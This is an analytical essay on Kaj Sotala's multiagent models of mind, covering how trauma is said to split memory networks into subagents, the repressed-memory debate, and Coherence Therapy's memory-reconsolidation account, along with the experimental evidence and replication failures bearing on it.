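# Memory reconsolidation and emotional learning in Kaj Sotala's multiagent models of mind

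## What is a subagent, and how does painful experience create one?

Multiagent models of mind describe a person as a collection of partly independent components, each with its own beliefs and goals, rather than as the single agent that everyday psychology assumes. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer and researcher, developed one such model in a long series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. He began the series in January 2019 as research for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

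In *Subagents, trauma and rationality* (14 August 2019), Sotala argues that painful experience splits a person's memories into groups that do not inform one another, and that this split causes many inner conflicts. His post of 8 October 2019 summarises *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, a book by the psychotherapists Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley. They argue that therapy can rewrite old emotional beliefs through reconsolidation, in which a reactivated memory can be changed for a time before the brain stores it again.

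In the *Sequence introduction* (2019), Sotala starts from the usual picture of people as agents who act on their beliefs to reach their goals. It poorly explains procrastination, indecision and akrasia (acting against one's better judgement). LessWrong's founding essays blamed such failures mostly on cognitive biases. Sotala thinks this was the essays' biggest flaw, since learning about biases does not seem to make people much more effective. He proposes instead that akrasia is a disagreement between subagents.

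A subagent is a part of the mind that can direct decisions based on its own beliefs and goals. Sotala notes in a wiki entry on the term that subagents can also be passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. Most of the argument about trauma works even if subagents are only passive in this sense.

Some of the vocabulary comes from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy that treats the mind as a group of "parts" one can talk with. An exile is a part that holds painful memories and the feelings attached to them. A protector is a subagent that keeps those memories out of awareness or steers the person away from whatever would trigger them. IFS therapists divide protectors into managers, which act in advance, and firefighters, which react once the pain has broken through. In an earlier post Sotala gave protectors one purpose, keeping the person out of dangerous situations,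 and the August post adds a second.

### From alarm to separate networks

Sotala presents the argument as fairly standard trauma theory. He draws mainly on clinicians, including Bessel van der Kolk, a psychiatrist, and Francine Shapiro, who developed EMDR, a therapy in which patients recall a distressing event while moving their eyes from side to side.

The process begins with a fast fear response. Mistaking a snake for a branch is more dangerous than mistaking a branch for a snake, so threat detection errs towards false alarms. The amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear, scans incoming sensations for patterns that accompanied danger in the past, and it can trigger a response before the person is conscious of the situation. Reasoning can calm a mild alarm, but severe distress overrides it completely.

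A memory network is a set of linked memories, feelings and beliefs that tend to become active together. After serious danger, the cues that were present join such a network, and any one of them can then trigger alarm. In an example Sotala takes from the trauma researchers Schauer and Elbert, the cues include neighbours, motorbikes and the smell of alcohol. Because these ordinary things have many links to the rest of a person's knowledge, daily life will keep activating the network unless something isolates it.

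An adult who left a violent home years ago has the information needed to reinterpret the old memories, but doing so takes reasoning, and activating the network shuts reasoning down. The network therefore stays unchanged, and only suppression remains. The protector now also diverts attention from thoughts that would activate the network. Sotala also describes this process without attributing intentions to the protector, saying that the brain learns by reinforcement that suppressing certain memories brings relief, and the habit grows stronger.

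Networks that are never active together cannot correct one another. A person who draws on different memories in different situations will behave inconsistently, and may at times seem like a different person. Painful experience creates a subagent by separating one set of beliefs and goals from the rest, and that set governs behaviour whenever its network is active.

Sotala's claim about blocked repair, that "any activation of the network will trigger an immediate emergency response", is too strong. If it were literally true, therapies in which patients revisit their trauma should fail. Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, review studies of people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after early childhood trauma. Trauma-focused treatment brought large improvements with few dropouts and few serious adverse events, and for most patients,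 preliminary training in emotional regulation added nothing. So most people can apparently work on very charged memories with a therapist's help. Sotala must accept some version of this, since the post ends by saying that tools for healing exist. Sotala could still make the weaker claim that people seldom reprocess such memories on their own because they avoid them. That is enough to explain why networks stay apart, but it makes avoidance the main cause rather than the shutdown of reasoning.

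### The continuum

Sotala places everyday procrastination and severe dissociation on one scale, according to how far a person's memory networks have come apart.

The mildest cases need not involve trauma. Two networks favour different actions, and once the person notices the discrepancy, the networks may merge on their own or with a simple exercise. "Ugh fields", a LessWrong term for topics that people flinch from thinking about, are slightly more serious. Suppose someone suffers a few penalties for ignoring official letters. The sight of an envelope becomes unpleasant, then even the thought of one, so the next bill goes unpaid and the late fee strengthens the flinch. Because the flinch comes before deliberate thought, the person never considers opening the letter. Sotala adds that such habits can steer decisions even when the original discomfort stays out of mind, and gives the example of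 an adult who prefers shoes without laces because of past embarrassment at not knowing how to tie them.

Negative beliefs about oneself fall in the middle, since daily life activates them too often for avoidance to work. Shapiro imagines a small girl who reaches for her father's hand just as his arm swings back and hits her in the face. The pain, together with a sense that something is wrong with her, becomes the centre of a network. Later rejections by siblings, teachers and boyfriends attach to this network, but good experiences do not. As an adult, she alternates between a network of bad memories and one of good memories. She may also know that nothing is wrong with her, but that knowledge is in another network and changes little. The example illustrates the theory but is not evidence that good experiences fail to attach.

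The upper part of the scale concerns inescapable danger. Animals and people under threat pass through a series of defensive states, from watchful stillness through fight or flight to immobility and collapse. Sotala follows Schauer and Elbert in connecting dissociation, a feeling of detachment from the world or one's own experience, with the immobile states. A child who lives with an abuser cannot usefully flee. Detachment lets the child keep functioning but leaves gaps in memory. In PTSD the memory is only partly suppressed, and a trigger makes the person relive the event. Several clinicians regard borderline personality disorder, with its swings between idealising and despising the same person, as a similar response. The top of the scale is dissociative identity disorder (DID, formerly multiple personality disorder), in which a person has two or more distinct identity states and reports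 gaps in memory.

This account is simple, but Sotala offers no way to measure fragmentation. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the procrastinator and the trauma patient are fragmented to different degrees or are alike only in that both avoid something.

### Do people lose painful memories?

Any account in which people keep memories out of awareness is open to the objections raised in the "memory wars" of the 1990s. Some therapists held that the mind can unconsciously repress a traumatic memory and that therapy can recover it. Memory researchers replied that suggestive therapy was producing memories of things that had never happened.

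Sotala quotes van der Kolk's account of a study by Linda Meyer Williams. According to van der Kolk, Williams interviewed 206 girls "between the ages of ten and twelve" who had come to a hospital after sexual abuse, and traced 136 of them seventeen years later, when 38 percent did not recall the abuse in their records. However, *Recall of Childhood Trauma* (Williams, 1994) gives the girls' ages as ten months to twelve years. The difference matters because adults remember little from their first years, whether or not anything terrible happened then. Williams's analysis covers 129 women, 49 of whom did not report the abuse. The rate was about 60 percent among those who had been six or younger at the time and 28 percent among those who had been seven or older. Among those who had been ten to twelve, the ages van der Kolk gives, Williams's year-by-year counts show that 15 of 59 did not report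 the abuse, or about one in four.

One in four is still a lot, and the study was careful. Staff had recorded the abuse when it came to light. The interviewers did not know the details of any case, and Williams counted a woman as remembering if she mentioned any abuse by the same man. Embarrassment does not explain the result well, because 68 percent of the women who did not mention the recorded abuse told the interviewer about other sexual abuse in childhood, the same share as among those who did mention it. False reports do not explain it well either, because in the 23 cases with medical evidence and the highest credibility rating, 52 percent of the women did not recall the abuse. One woman said an uncle had died before she was born, killed by the mother of a boy he had molested. The records from 1974 showed that he had abused her too, when she was four.

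Later work found less forgetting. In *A prospective study of memory for child sexual abuse*, Goodman and colleagues (2003) interviewed 175 people with documented histories of abuse, and 81 percent reported it. They concluded that people who don't report abuse have not necessarily lost access to the memory, though they could not rule that out for some participants. In *Memory for Abuse*, Freyd (2003) questioned how much can be learned from this sample, which came from criminal prosecutions. Children whose cases reach court presumably go over the events many times, which helps them remember, so the share of all abused people who would not report the abuse could well be higher than the 19 percent in this study.

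Whatever the right rate, people can fail to recall an event without having suppressed it. If pain caused the forgetting, we would expect people to forget worse abuse more often. But Williams found no reliable link between forgetting and force, penetration or injury, and Goodman and colleagues found that people were more likely to report more severe abuse. Kristen Alexander and colleagues (2005), in *Traumatic Impact Predicts Long-Term Memory for Documented Child Sexual Abuse*, found that people with more severe PTSD symptoms had more accurate memories. Williams's participants were more likely to have forgotten abuse by someone close to them, which fits Sotala's account better, because a child who depends on the abuser has the most reason not to think about it. But the association was borderline once Williams controlled for age and severity (p = 0.053), and families may also discourage talk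 about such abuse. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, in the University of Washington's *Remembering and forgetting childhood sexual abuse* (1998), argued that people can forget some abuse by normal means, for instance because they never classed the event as abuse and so lack a category under which to retrieve it.

Forgotten memories can also return. Williams (1995), in *Recovered Memories of Abuse in Women with Documented Child Sexual Victimization Histories*, reports that 16 percent of the 80 women who remembered the abuse said there had been a time when they did not. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2025), who are critics of repression, agree in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* that some recovered memories are genuine. For example, a person may always have remembered an event but come to see it as abuse only years later. They object to the idea that a memory can be stored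 intact in the unconscious. They think nobody can test this idea, and they say it conflicts with a large body of research in which people generally remember traumatic events well.

Sotala anticipates much of this. Sotala makes no strong claim about memories that surface in therapy, and says that some are probably genuine and others not. The post counts deliberate efforts to avoid a thought as suppression, and many critics of repression accept that people make such efforts. Sotala assumes that these efforts can become automatic with practice, as other skills do, and cites an experiment in which people who had been trained to forget words tied to a cue later recalled fewer of them, even when the cue appeared too briefly to notice. Sotala notes that nobody had replicated the experiment.

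However, the account is closer to repression than the post suggests. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (2025) lists van der Kolk among the proponents of repression who theorised that memory for childhood abuse works differently from other memory. In a survey that Otgaar and colleagues cite, 83 percent of 402 Italian cognitive behavioural therapists and trainees believed that traumatic memories are often inaccessible because they are painful. Many clinicians accept what Sotala calls standard trauma theory, but memory researchers dispute much of it. The account also allows a terrible memory to be either overwhelming, as in PTSD, or missing, as in dissociation, and gives no rule precise enough to predict which will happen to whom.

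### The dispute over dissociative identity disorder

Sotala writes that a child under extreme and contradictory demands may develop "extreme amnesiac walls" between memory networks. He acknowledges the debate over whether dissociative identity disorder (DID) is real and says he lacks the expertise to have a strong opinion.

Part of that debate is about causes. In the trauma model, dissociation is a learned way of surviving prolonged abuse. In the sociocognitive model, the media, culture and suggestive therapists lead people with real psychological complaints to believe that they consist of several identities. The debate is unresolved. *Electroconvulsive therapy in an adolescent with dissociative identity disorder and depression* (2026), a case report, states that the evidence consistently supports the trauma model. *Stuck between a rock and an unnecessarily hard place* (2026), an interview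 study of psychiatric inpatients, treats the link with severe childhood trauma as established and also presents the sociocognitive view. Bachrach and Huntjens observe that newer versions of the two models have moved closer together. They also note that no prospective study has followed the course of the disorder, so accounts of how it begins rely heavily on adult patients' memories.

The evidence is less favorable to Sotala on the memory walls between identities. For about twenty years, researchers have used objective memory tasks to test whether information learned in one identity is available in another. Bachrach and Huntjens report that it repeatedly was, for both neutral and trauma-related material. They suggest that patients' memories are intact, but that beliefs about memory, such as a fear of going crazy if the past comes back, stop patients from retrieving them. Huntjens has a stake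 in a rival approach, having studied schema therapy as a treatment for DID, but the finding that information transfers between identities does not depend on that therapy working.

This result suggests that Sotala's picture of sealed compartments is wrong even for DID, where it should fit best. But it gives some support to another part of his account, because avoidance that people mistake for absence of memory is close to what a protector is supposed to do. The model that Bachrach and Huntjens favour also places people on a continuum, where everyone shifts between emotional states but people with DID shift more abruptly.

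### Separation without trauma

In Slate Star Codex's *Mental Mountains* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pictures the mind as a landscape of valleys that hold separate pieces of a person's model of the world, with consciousness as a distant capital whose messengers can carry only short letters. Alexander asks why a mind would have such barriers, and proposes that it is because generalising is hard. Suppose Goofus is mean and Gallant is kind except on one bad day, when he happens to be wearing a red shirt. A learner that splits its experience too readily will conclude that Gallant is dangerous in red, while one that splits too little will average the two men and expect everyone to be moderately nice. Any learner has to settle somewhere between these errors, and will end up with a patchwork of rules that hold in some contexts but not others.

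The patchwork is mostly useful. Alexander lived in Japan for some years, learned how to behave there, and dropped nearly all of it on returning to the United States, except a habit of bowing when handed an object. No painful experience was needed to keep the two sets of expectations separate. Alexander suggests that people differ in how high the barriers between such sets are, and that the same tendency could produce slightly inconsistent beliefs, the parts that IFS therapists find, or, at the extreme, multiple personalities. Alexander tried IFS and got no answer from any part, but accepts Sotala's reading of subagents as beliefs.

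The two explanations are compatible, since Sotala also allows for separation without trauma in mild cases. Context-dependent learning explains why the mind keeps separate networks, and pain may explain why some of them stay separate after the person has noticed the contradiction. If Alexander is right, though, inconsistent behaviour is poor evidence of hidden pain, because an ordinary learning system would produce many inconsistencies anyway.

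### Is healing necessary for rationality?

Sotala concludes that emotional work on past trauma is "necessary for effective instrumental and epistemic rationality", that is, for reaching one's goals and holding true beliefs. Sotala argues that everyone avoids painful thoughts, and that this avoidance becomes automatic and then limits which options and beliefs a person can consider.

I think most of this is plausible, and it gives a reason to expect that some errors will be hard to correct with information. Explaining late fees to someone who cannot bear to open a letter will not help them. But healing would be necessary only if errors of this kind caused most failures of reasoning and people could not work around them without it.

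Sotala's own work supplies counterexamples. The *Sequence introduction* says that people change their behaviour when they find it likely enough that the new behaviour is better, no powerful subagent, such as a protector, blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to consider anything new. Only the second condition involves old pain. People can also fail to change because they lack evidence or time, and trauma therapy provides neither. Old pain can also be bypassed, as when an instructional video ended the shoelace problem.

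Alexander also questions how far the pattern extends. People with a phobia or an inhibition often say they know the fear is groundless but feel it anyway. But Alexander has never heard anyone say they know climate change is real but can't make themselves vote to prevent it. Political and factual errors may therefore work differently from emotional ones, though Alexander is unsure how much this difference matters.

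The claim also depends on how broadly one defines "trauma". Shapiro counts any event with a lasting negative effect on the self as traumatic, and Sotala's conclusion covers everything from rape and combat to mildly unpleasant thoughts. With a definition this broad, almost every stubborn error can be linked to some trauma, which makes the claim hard to refute. With a narrow definition, researchers could test the claim by measuring whether people reason better about unrelated matters after successful trauma therapy, but Sotala cites no study that has done so.

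## What is an emotional schema, and how is it supposed to be rewritten?

In *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, Ecker, Ticic and Hulley argue that new learning during reconsolidation can erase, not just suppress, an old emotional belief. Sotala summarizes what they think these beliefs contain and how a therapist can reach them.

An emotional schema is an unconscious model that a person forms in response to an intensely emotional experience. It has three layers: raw memories of what happened and how it felt, a model of the problem (a general belief about how the world works and what will hurt), and a solution (a strategy for avoiding that hurt). People who come to therapy usually know only the solution, because it shows up as the symptom. On this view, the symptom has a purpose, even when it does the person a lot of harm.

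### Richard

The book's first detailed case is a man in his thirties called Richard. His colleagues admired his work, but he suffered from serious self-doubt. When he considered speaking at the daily technical meeting, he thought things like "Who am I to think I know what's right?" and kept his opinions to himself.

The therapist asked Richard to imagine making useful comments at a meeting and feeling confident about them. If his self-doubt protected him from something, imagining himself without it should bring that threat to mind. The exercise brought up memories of his father, an assertive man whom Richard remembered as obnoxious and hated. From these memories Richard had concluded that people who speak with confidence oppress others, who then hate them for it. His solution was to doubt himself whenever he began to feel sure. The doubt was painful, but he expected other people's hatred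 to be worse.

Richard and the therapist put this belief into the most emotional words they could find and wrote it on a card. He read the card every day, without disputing it, and noticed how true it felt. Two weeks later he described a recent meeting where he had thought of a solution to a problem but kept quiet. A moment later a colleague had confidently suggested it, and Richard saw that people were pleased. This surprised him, and Sotala thinks he could notice the discrepancy only because he had already made his assumption explicit.

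The therapist then had Richard return in imagination to the moment when he had held back, and drew his attention to why he was reluctant and how certain he felt that people would dislike him. Next, Richard relived hearing the colleague's suggestion and seeing the pleased faces. The therapist led him through this pairing repeatedly. The book calls this juxtaposition, which means experiencing an old emotional belief and a contradicting one as true at the same time. Richard took home a second card with the two beliefs side by side.

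At a later meeting Richard reported that the self-doubt had gone and that speaking up no longer felt like a big deal. The therapist tried to provoke the old fear. Richard was silent for a few seconds, then said that it didn't trouble him any more and that "it seems a little strange that it ever did".

### The general procedure

According to this theory, a memory opens to change only if the person recalls it and also experiences a prediction mismatch, a difference between what the active memory leads them to expect and what they perceive. Ecker (2020), in *Erasing Problematic Emotional Learnings*, turns this into seven steps, which Coherence Therapy follows explicitly.

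The first three steps are preparation, which can take many sessions. The client describes the symptom and when it occurs, retrieves the schema behind it and puts it into words while feeling it, and then looks with the therapist for knowledge or experience that contradicts it. The next three steps change the schema. The client reactivates it, experiences the contradiction alongside it, and repeats the pairing two or three times, which takes minutes. The last step is to check whether the change is real.

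Preparation is slow because the therapist does not know at first what the client has learned, and two clients with the same symptom may have quite different schemas. Laboratory researchers, by contrast, know exactly what their subjects have learned because they taught it to them.

One of Ecker's clients, Jason, was in his mid-fifties and had changed jobs or careers every two or three years, which he blamed on a lack of discipline. Ecker asked him to imagine staying in one job for years. Within seconds Jason was tapping his thigh and seeing images of his father, who had spent his life bitter and depressed in a factory job. Jason had concluded that staying in one career kills a person's spirit, so he had to leave each one before that happened to him. Understanding this did not help, and at the third session the idea of staying still felt dangerous.

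Ecker then remembered that Jason volunteered at a special education school and admired its teachers, who had spent many years in one career and found it absorbing. Jason closed his eyes and pictured his father on one side and the teachers on the other. After a few repetitions, he said it was upsetting to see that the expectations behind his whole life were "a phony". He took a teaching job a few months after the therapy and was still happy in it six years later, when he came back about a relationship problem.

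The teachers worked as counterevidence because they contradicted Jason's exact belief. Compliments on his abilities would presumably have done nothing. Sotala makes the same point with a person who seems to believe "I will always fail". If the underlying belief is that jealous people hurt successful people, reminders of past successes won't contradict it and might even make the person more anxious.

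One of Sotala's readers doubted that anyone can hold two beliefs in mind at once, and asked whether switching between them quickly would work. Sotala replied that in some of the book's transcripts the clients do seem to alternate. He thinks both beliefs need to feel true and the person needs to notice the conflict, much as people say "oh" when someone points out their mistake. If this doesn't happen, the person has probably not reached one of the beliefs or has misidentified it.

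The schema is supposed to be gone when the symptom stops, the old feeling no longer arises in situations that used to trigger it, and both changes last without effort. Ecker counts a case as verified only if these three markers hold for many months in every situation that used to produce the symptom. By that standard, Jason's six years are much better evidence than Richard's later meeting, though in both cases we have only the therapist's report. The book also takes the markers as proof that reconsolidation occurred, which follows only if nothing else can produce them.

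Erasure removes the generalisation but leaves the memory of events. Someone who learns through later experience that people can like them may lose the belief "I am inherently dislikable" but still remember being disliked. Richard lost an overgeneralisation from too few examples, and Sotala suspects he kept the idea that some behaviour, such as his father's, makes people hate you.

### Why the therapist does not argue

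In Coherence Therapy, therapists must resist the temptation to dispute a client's belief, such as Richard's belief that confidence makes people hateful. If they dispute it too early, the client may push the belief away before it is fully active, and a contradiction can only change a belief that is active. Richard therefore spent two weeks letting his belief feel true before anyone contradicted it.

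The book contrasts this with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a widely used treatment that works on patients' thoughts and habits. As Sotala describes it, CBT assumes that some beliefs are irrational and then tries to disprove them. He has often heard the complaint that CBT therefore risks belittling negative emotions that come from seeing the world correctly. He also thinks that when two parts of your mind disagree, it is good reasoning to try to find out which one is right without prejudging, because someone who decides in advance will sometimes reject a true belief.

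An example from Sotala makes the contrast look less sharp. He describes a CBT session with Walter, who believed after a breakup that nobody could have a relationship with him. The therapist played a friend who had just been through a breakup, and while explaining why this did not make the friend a failure, Walter realised that he wasn't one either. Sotala counts this as a juxtaposition. If he is right, CBT can meet the book's requirements, and the real difference is between telling people that they are wrong and helping them notice a contradiction for themselves.

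Coherence therapists are not neutral either. Another reader objected that calling something a "symptom" assumes that the beliefs behind it are false. Sotala answered that the word only means something disruptive enough to bring a person to therapy, and that nobody knows at the start which beliefs are mistaken. That is a fair reply about the early sessions, but Ecker had decided which belief should go by the time he asked Jason to picture the teachers.

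### When the schema does not change

Some schemas are true, so there may be no genuine evidence against them. Others may be false but hard to contradict in a therapy session. For example, a client might believe that nobody in his life understands him, and discount his therapist's understanding because the therapist is paid.

The change itself can also frighten people. A second schema may predict that losing the first will do harm, and the therapist then has to take the second through the whole procedure before returning to the first. Ecker describes a related obstacle, in which a client resists the juxtaposition because they couldn't bear the distress that would follow. Jason needed two sessions to grieve over the life he had built around a mistake. For someone with less tolerance for distress, the therapist first has to make that grief bearable.

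Many problems take several rounds. One reader who used the method on themselves said it typically took about three, both in the book's cases and in their own experience, and complained that the theory does not explain this well. Sotala suggested that the same belief may be stored with many different situations, each needing its own juxtaposition, or that it may rest on several experiences. Richard's second card was meant to deal with this. Sotala's explanation is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to interpret, because a therapist can always suppose that another copy of the schema remains.

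### Which belief survives?

A contradiction between two beliefs does not show which one is false. *A cautionary note on Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, posted on LessWrong in February 2020, describes a reader's experience of trying the book's method alone for about a month. Bringing two contradictory beliefs together did seem to force a resolution, but fairly often the belief the writer considered false became stronger, and the good experience set against it turned into something horrific that fitted it. The writer saw no reason to expect otherwise, since whatever resolves such conflicts in the brain has no special access to reality and can use only the beliefs already there.

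The writer's own examples were too personal to share, so the writer adapted one to Richard. Suppose that Richard also has slight doubts about his ability to read body language. He sees his colleagues look pleased, and concludes that they actually hated the speaker and that he cannot read people at all. He now has two problems. (The real case was milder, and the writer later reversed it.)

Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose Richard is 90 percent sure that people hate confident speakers and 90 percent sure that he reads rooms well. If he does read rooms well, he will see pleased faces 5 percent of the time if his schema is true and 95 percent of the time if it is false. If he reads them badly, the chance is 50 percent either way. By Bayes' rule, seeing pleased faces once should lower his confidence in the schema from 90 percent to about 49 percent. But if he starts out only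 70 percent sure that he reads rooms well, his confidence in the schema falls only to about 67 percent, and his confidence that he reads rooms well falls to about 40 percent. These numbers are made up, and they don't show how a schema could get stronger, because seeing pleased faces never raises his confidence in it. The schema would get stronger if Richard reinterpreted the memory and then counted it as another case of people hating a confident speaker.

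PJ Eby, a self-help coach who has taught reconsolidation techniques for about a decade, offered another explanation in the comments on *A cautionary note on Unlocking the Emotional Brain*. People who remember harsh parents often try to imagine them acting lovingly. According to Eby, this first attempt always makes things worse, because they change how the parents behave but not what they assume the parents believed. The imagined parent is kind but still considers the child an idiot. Eby advises changing that assumption instead, for example by supposing that the parent never thought the child was stupid, and then letting the scene play out.

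Other commenters thought the writer had misread the book by treating one belief as bad and trying to destroy it. One who had been through Coherence Therapy said that schemas are partly correct but incomplete, and that the aim is a new belief that accounts for all the evidence. Sotala knew someone whose negative beliefs about another person had also grown stronger, though she later fixed this and kept using the technique. He said that if the wrong belief seems to have prevailed, the person must still hold another belief that conflicts with it, and he advised looking for the evidence behind that other belief.

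This works only while some disagreement remains. As another commenter pointed out, someone who keeps resolving every inner objection could end up with beliefs that are consistent but wrong, and would then feel no discomfort to warn them. Sotala accepts that integrating beliefs always carries some risk of this, but thinks that people who never try will not have good beliefs either.

In the same discussion, a commenter who had flashbacks about a sadistic teacher resolved them by imagining a group of parents storming into the classroom and throwing the teacher out for good. Sotala suggested that the scene carried a true belief, that someone could in principle have stepped in. Perhaps it did, but the commenter knew the event had never happened, and the scene still felt real enough to work. The method seems to depend on what a person can experience as true, which makes the choice of counterevidence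 very important.

### Are schemas subagents?

Richard's schema contains beliefs, has a goal (to avoid being hated), and directs what he does at meetings, so it is a subagent in the sense used so far. Sotala concludes that in many situations subagents probably are schemas. In the terms of Internal Family Systems (IFS), he matches protectors to the problem and solution layers and exiles to the original memories. He does not extend this to all subagents, because he also uses the word for subsystems that recognise objects or do arithmetic, which have no painful past to avoid.

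Eby questions whether we need agents at all if subagents are beliefs. His example is a man called Joe, whose mother punished him for bragging and told him that pride comes before a fall. A therapist helps Joe drop the belief that bragging leads to disaster. Joe starts promoting his work, but feels oddly bad about it and stops. An IFS therapist might say that a part of him objected. Eby says Joe also learned from his mother that he would grow up obnoxious and unloved unless someone punished him for bragging, so he now punishes himself. In this explanation, one belief supports another, and no part of Joe objects.

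Eby objects that talk of parts can explain any behaviour, since one can always invent a part that wants it. He also argues that people don't have to negotiate with parts to change, because therapies that never mention parts also work. In his view, IFS succeeds when it happens to produce a juxtaposition, and a therapist who aims for one directly will succeed faster.

Sotala replied on 29 October 2019 and conceded much of this. He agreed that IFS is too anthropomorphic and said he would now write his earlier post on it differently. But he saw little difference between saying that a protector watches for threats and reacts to them and saying that the brain stores a record of past danger signs together with a response. To him, the second just describes how the first works. Similarly, biologists say that evolution selects for a trait without believing that evolution wants anything.

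He also defended IFS as a practical method. Thinking about rules tempted him to treat his bad habits as errors to delete, whereas thinking about parts led him to ask whether the parts knew something he had missed. IFS also may not need counterevidence as specific as Jason's teachers. Sotala thinks every schema of this kind ends in the prediction that some feeling would be unbearable. IFS therapists help clients recall the painful memory from a calm and curious state called Self. If the client can do this without feeling terrible, the experience contradicts that prediction, whatever else the schema contains.

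Eby answered that Sotala had used "an awful lot of words to basically concede my point", and Sotala cheerfully agreed that they had mostly been disagreeing about emphasis. A few days later he wondered whether the practice he had been calling IFS was closer to Coherence Therapy.

Eby is right that the theory does not need agents, but his complaint that they explain too much also applies to schemas. Joe's second belief emerges only after the first change fails, and after any relapse a therapist can propose a hidden belief as easily as a hidden part. Either account would be easier to test if, before trying to change anything, therapists wrote down the beliefs they expected to find.

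## Does the evidence support the reconsolidation account?

Ecker, Ticic and Hulley argue that juxtaposition works because it meets the brain's conditions for rewriting a memory. Their argument depends on three claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: that reactivating a memory can make it changeable, that a prediction mismatch is what makes it changeable, and that lasting change in therapy happens this way.

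### Can a reactivated memory change?

For most of the twentieth century, researchers thought a memory was fragile only for a short time after learning. They believed that once the brain had stored it, later experience could suppress but not remove it. The main evidence came from extinction, in which an animal that fears a tone hears it many times without a shock. The fear fades, but it often returns with time, in a new place, or after a few unexpected shocks. The animal seems to have kept the old memory and added a new one that competes with it.

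An experiment by Nader, Schafe and LeDoux in 2000 challenged this view. *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy* (Lane, Ryan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock, played the tone alone up to 14 days later, and immediately injected anisomycin into the amygdala. Anisomycin stops cells from making the new proteins needed to store a memory. In later tests these rats showed no fear, while rats injected with salt water were just as afraid as before. The drug had no effect if the rats had not just heard the tone, or if the team waited six hours after the tone to inject it. Hearing the tone again had apparently made an old memory unstable for a few hours.

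This does not prove that the memory was gone, because a rat that has lost a memory behaves like one that cannot retrieve it. Published studies may also overstate the effect. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald et al., 2020) found evidence of publication bias in studies of whether drugs can remove an animal's fear of a place in this way.

Human studies have used milder drugs, such as propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline. Lane and colleagues cite a study in which patients with PTSD took propranolol just after recalling their trauma and later reacted less strongly to the memory. But Coherence Therapy relies on new learning, not drugs, to change the old memory, and drug studies cannot show that new learning does this.

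In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues tested whether new learning could change an old fear memory. On the first day, participants saw coloured squares, one of which came with a mild shock 37.5 percent of the time. On the second day, everyone went through extinction, seeing the squares without shocks. One group saw the shock square once ten minutes before extinction, another saw it six hours before, and a third had no reminder. On the third day, fear had returned in all but the ten-minute group. A year later, Schiller's team retested some of the participants after unexpected shocks and found the same pattern. They concluded that the safe experience had become part of the old memory while it was unstable.

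*No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment's critical comparison with 62 people in each group. That sample size gave a 90 percent chance of detecting the average effect from earlier human studies. Fear returned in both groups. On a standardised measure of sweating, it rose by 0.21 with the reminder and 0.16 without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.35). Unexpected shocks also brought the fear back about equally in both groups.

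The replication also revealed that Schiller's team had misreported how they excluded participants. In a 2018 correction they said they had judged people's responses qualitatively while collecting and analysing the data. Even the corrected criteria do not match what they did, since three people they included fail the criteria and nine they excluded meet them. Researchers with this much freedom in choosing whom to exclude can easily produce a spurious effect without meaning to.

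Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks also failed to replicate a well-known study of finger-tapping sequences in 2016. In four direct replications with 64 people in total, learning a new sequence after recalling an old one did not damage memory of the old one.

Some later studies did find the effect. Chalkia and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis in which a reminder before extinction had a small to moderate benefit for fear in humans but no significant benefit in animals. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that small studies with null results have gone unpublished. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* also reports a loss of fear when extinction follows a reminder. But according to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, only a minority of later studies have replicated Schiller's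 finding.

New information can more easily enter memories that are less emotional. Lane and colleagues describe an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues in which people learned a set of objects and, two days later, a second set. Some received a reminder of the first session just before learning the second set. When everyone later tried to recall the first set, the people who had received a reminder often included objects from the second, and the others almost never did. But the reminded people may have confused the two sessions, and gaining false items is different from losing a belief.

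### Does a mismatch open the memory?

Nader's experiment suggested that recalling a memory was enough to make it unstable. But Pedreira, Pérez-Cuesta and Maldonado (2004) studied crabs that had learned to associate a place with a visual threat, and found that drugs disrupted the memory only if the crabs had returned to the place and the threat had failed to appear. A visit of less than an hour made the old memory vulnerable, while a longer visit led to extinction.

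Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2013), in *Prediction error governs pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear*, concluded that people also need a prediction error before a drug can weaken a learned fear. Whether a reminder produces an error depends on what the person learned earlier. For example, a missing shock will surprise someone who has received one after every picture, but not someone who has received one only occasionally.

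A recent mouse study, *The clinically relevant MEK inhibitor mirdametinib combined with D-cycloserine and prediction error*, points the same way. A drug had no effect when the reminder was a 30-second tone, but disrupted the fear memory when the tone lasted 60 seconds. The researchers attribute this difference to surprise at the longer tone. However, the longer tone also doubled the mice's exposure, and the groups in the second experiment had only six to eight mice each.

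Ecker counts at least 30 studies since the crab experiment that confirm the mismatch requirement. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many studies failed to confirm it. One failure comes from the Amsterdam laboratory that produced much of the human evidence. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) reports the laboratory's attempt to repeat one of its own earlier results. Participants experienced zero, one, or several prediction errors and then took propranolol. One error should have made the memory open to change, but the group with one error showed no sign of this a day later. The comparison groups also did not differ as expected, so the result is hard to interpret.

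Defenders of reconsolidation reply that memories become changeable only under certain boundary conditions, which the failed studies may not have met. This is reasonable up to a point, since a reminder shouldn't be expected to work if it involves no surprise, or "mismatch". Ecker (2015) used this mismatch requirement to reinterpret many studies by researchers who had not considered it. In his later chapter, Ecker adds that even researchers who know about the requirement sometimes overlook a mismatch in their own procedure. But if people decide whether there was a mismatch only after seeing the result, no result can count against the theory.

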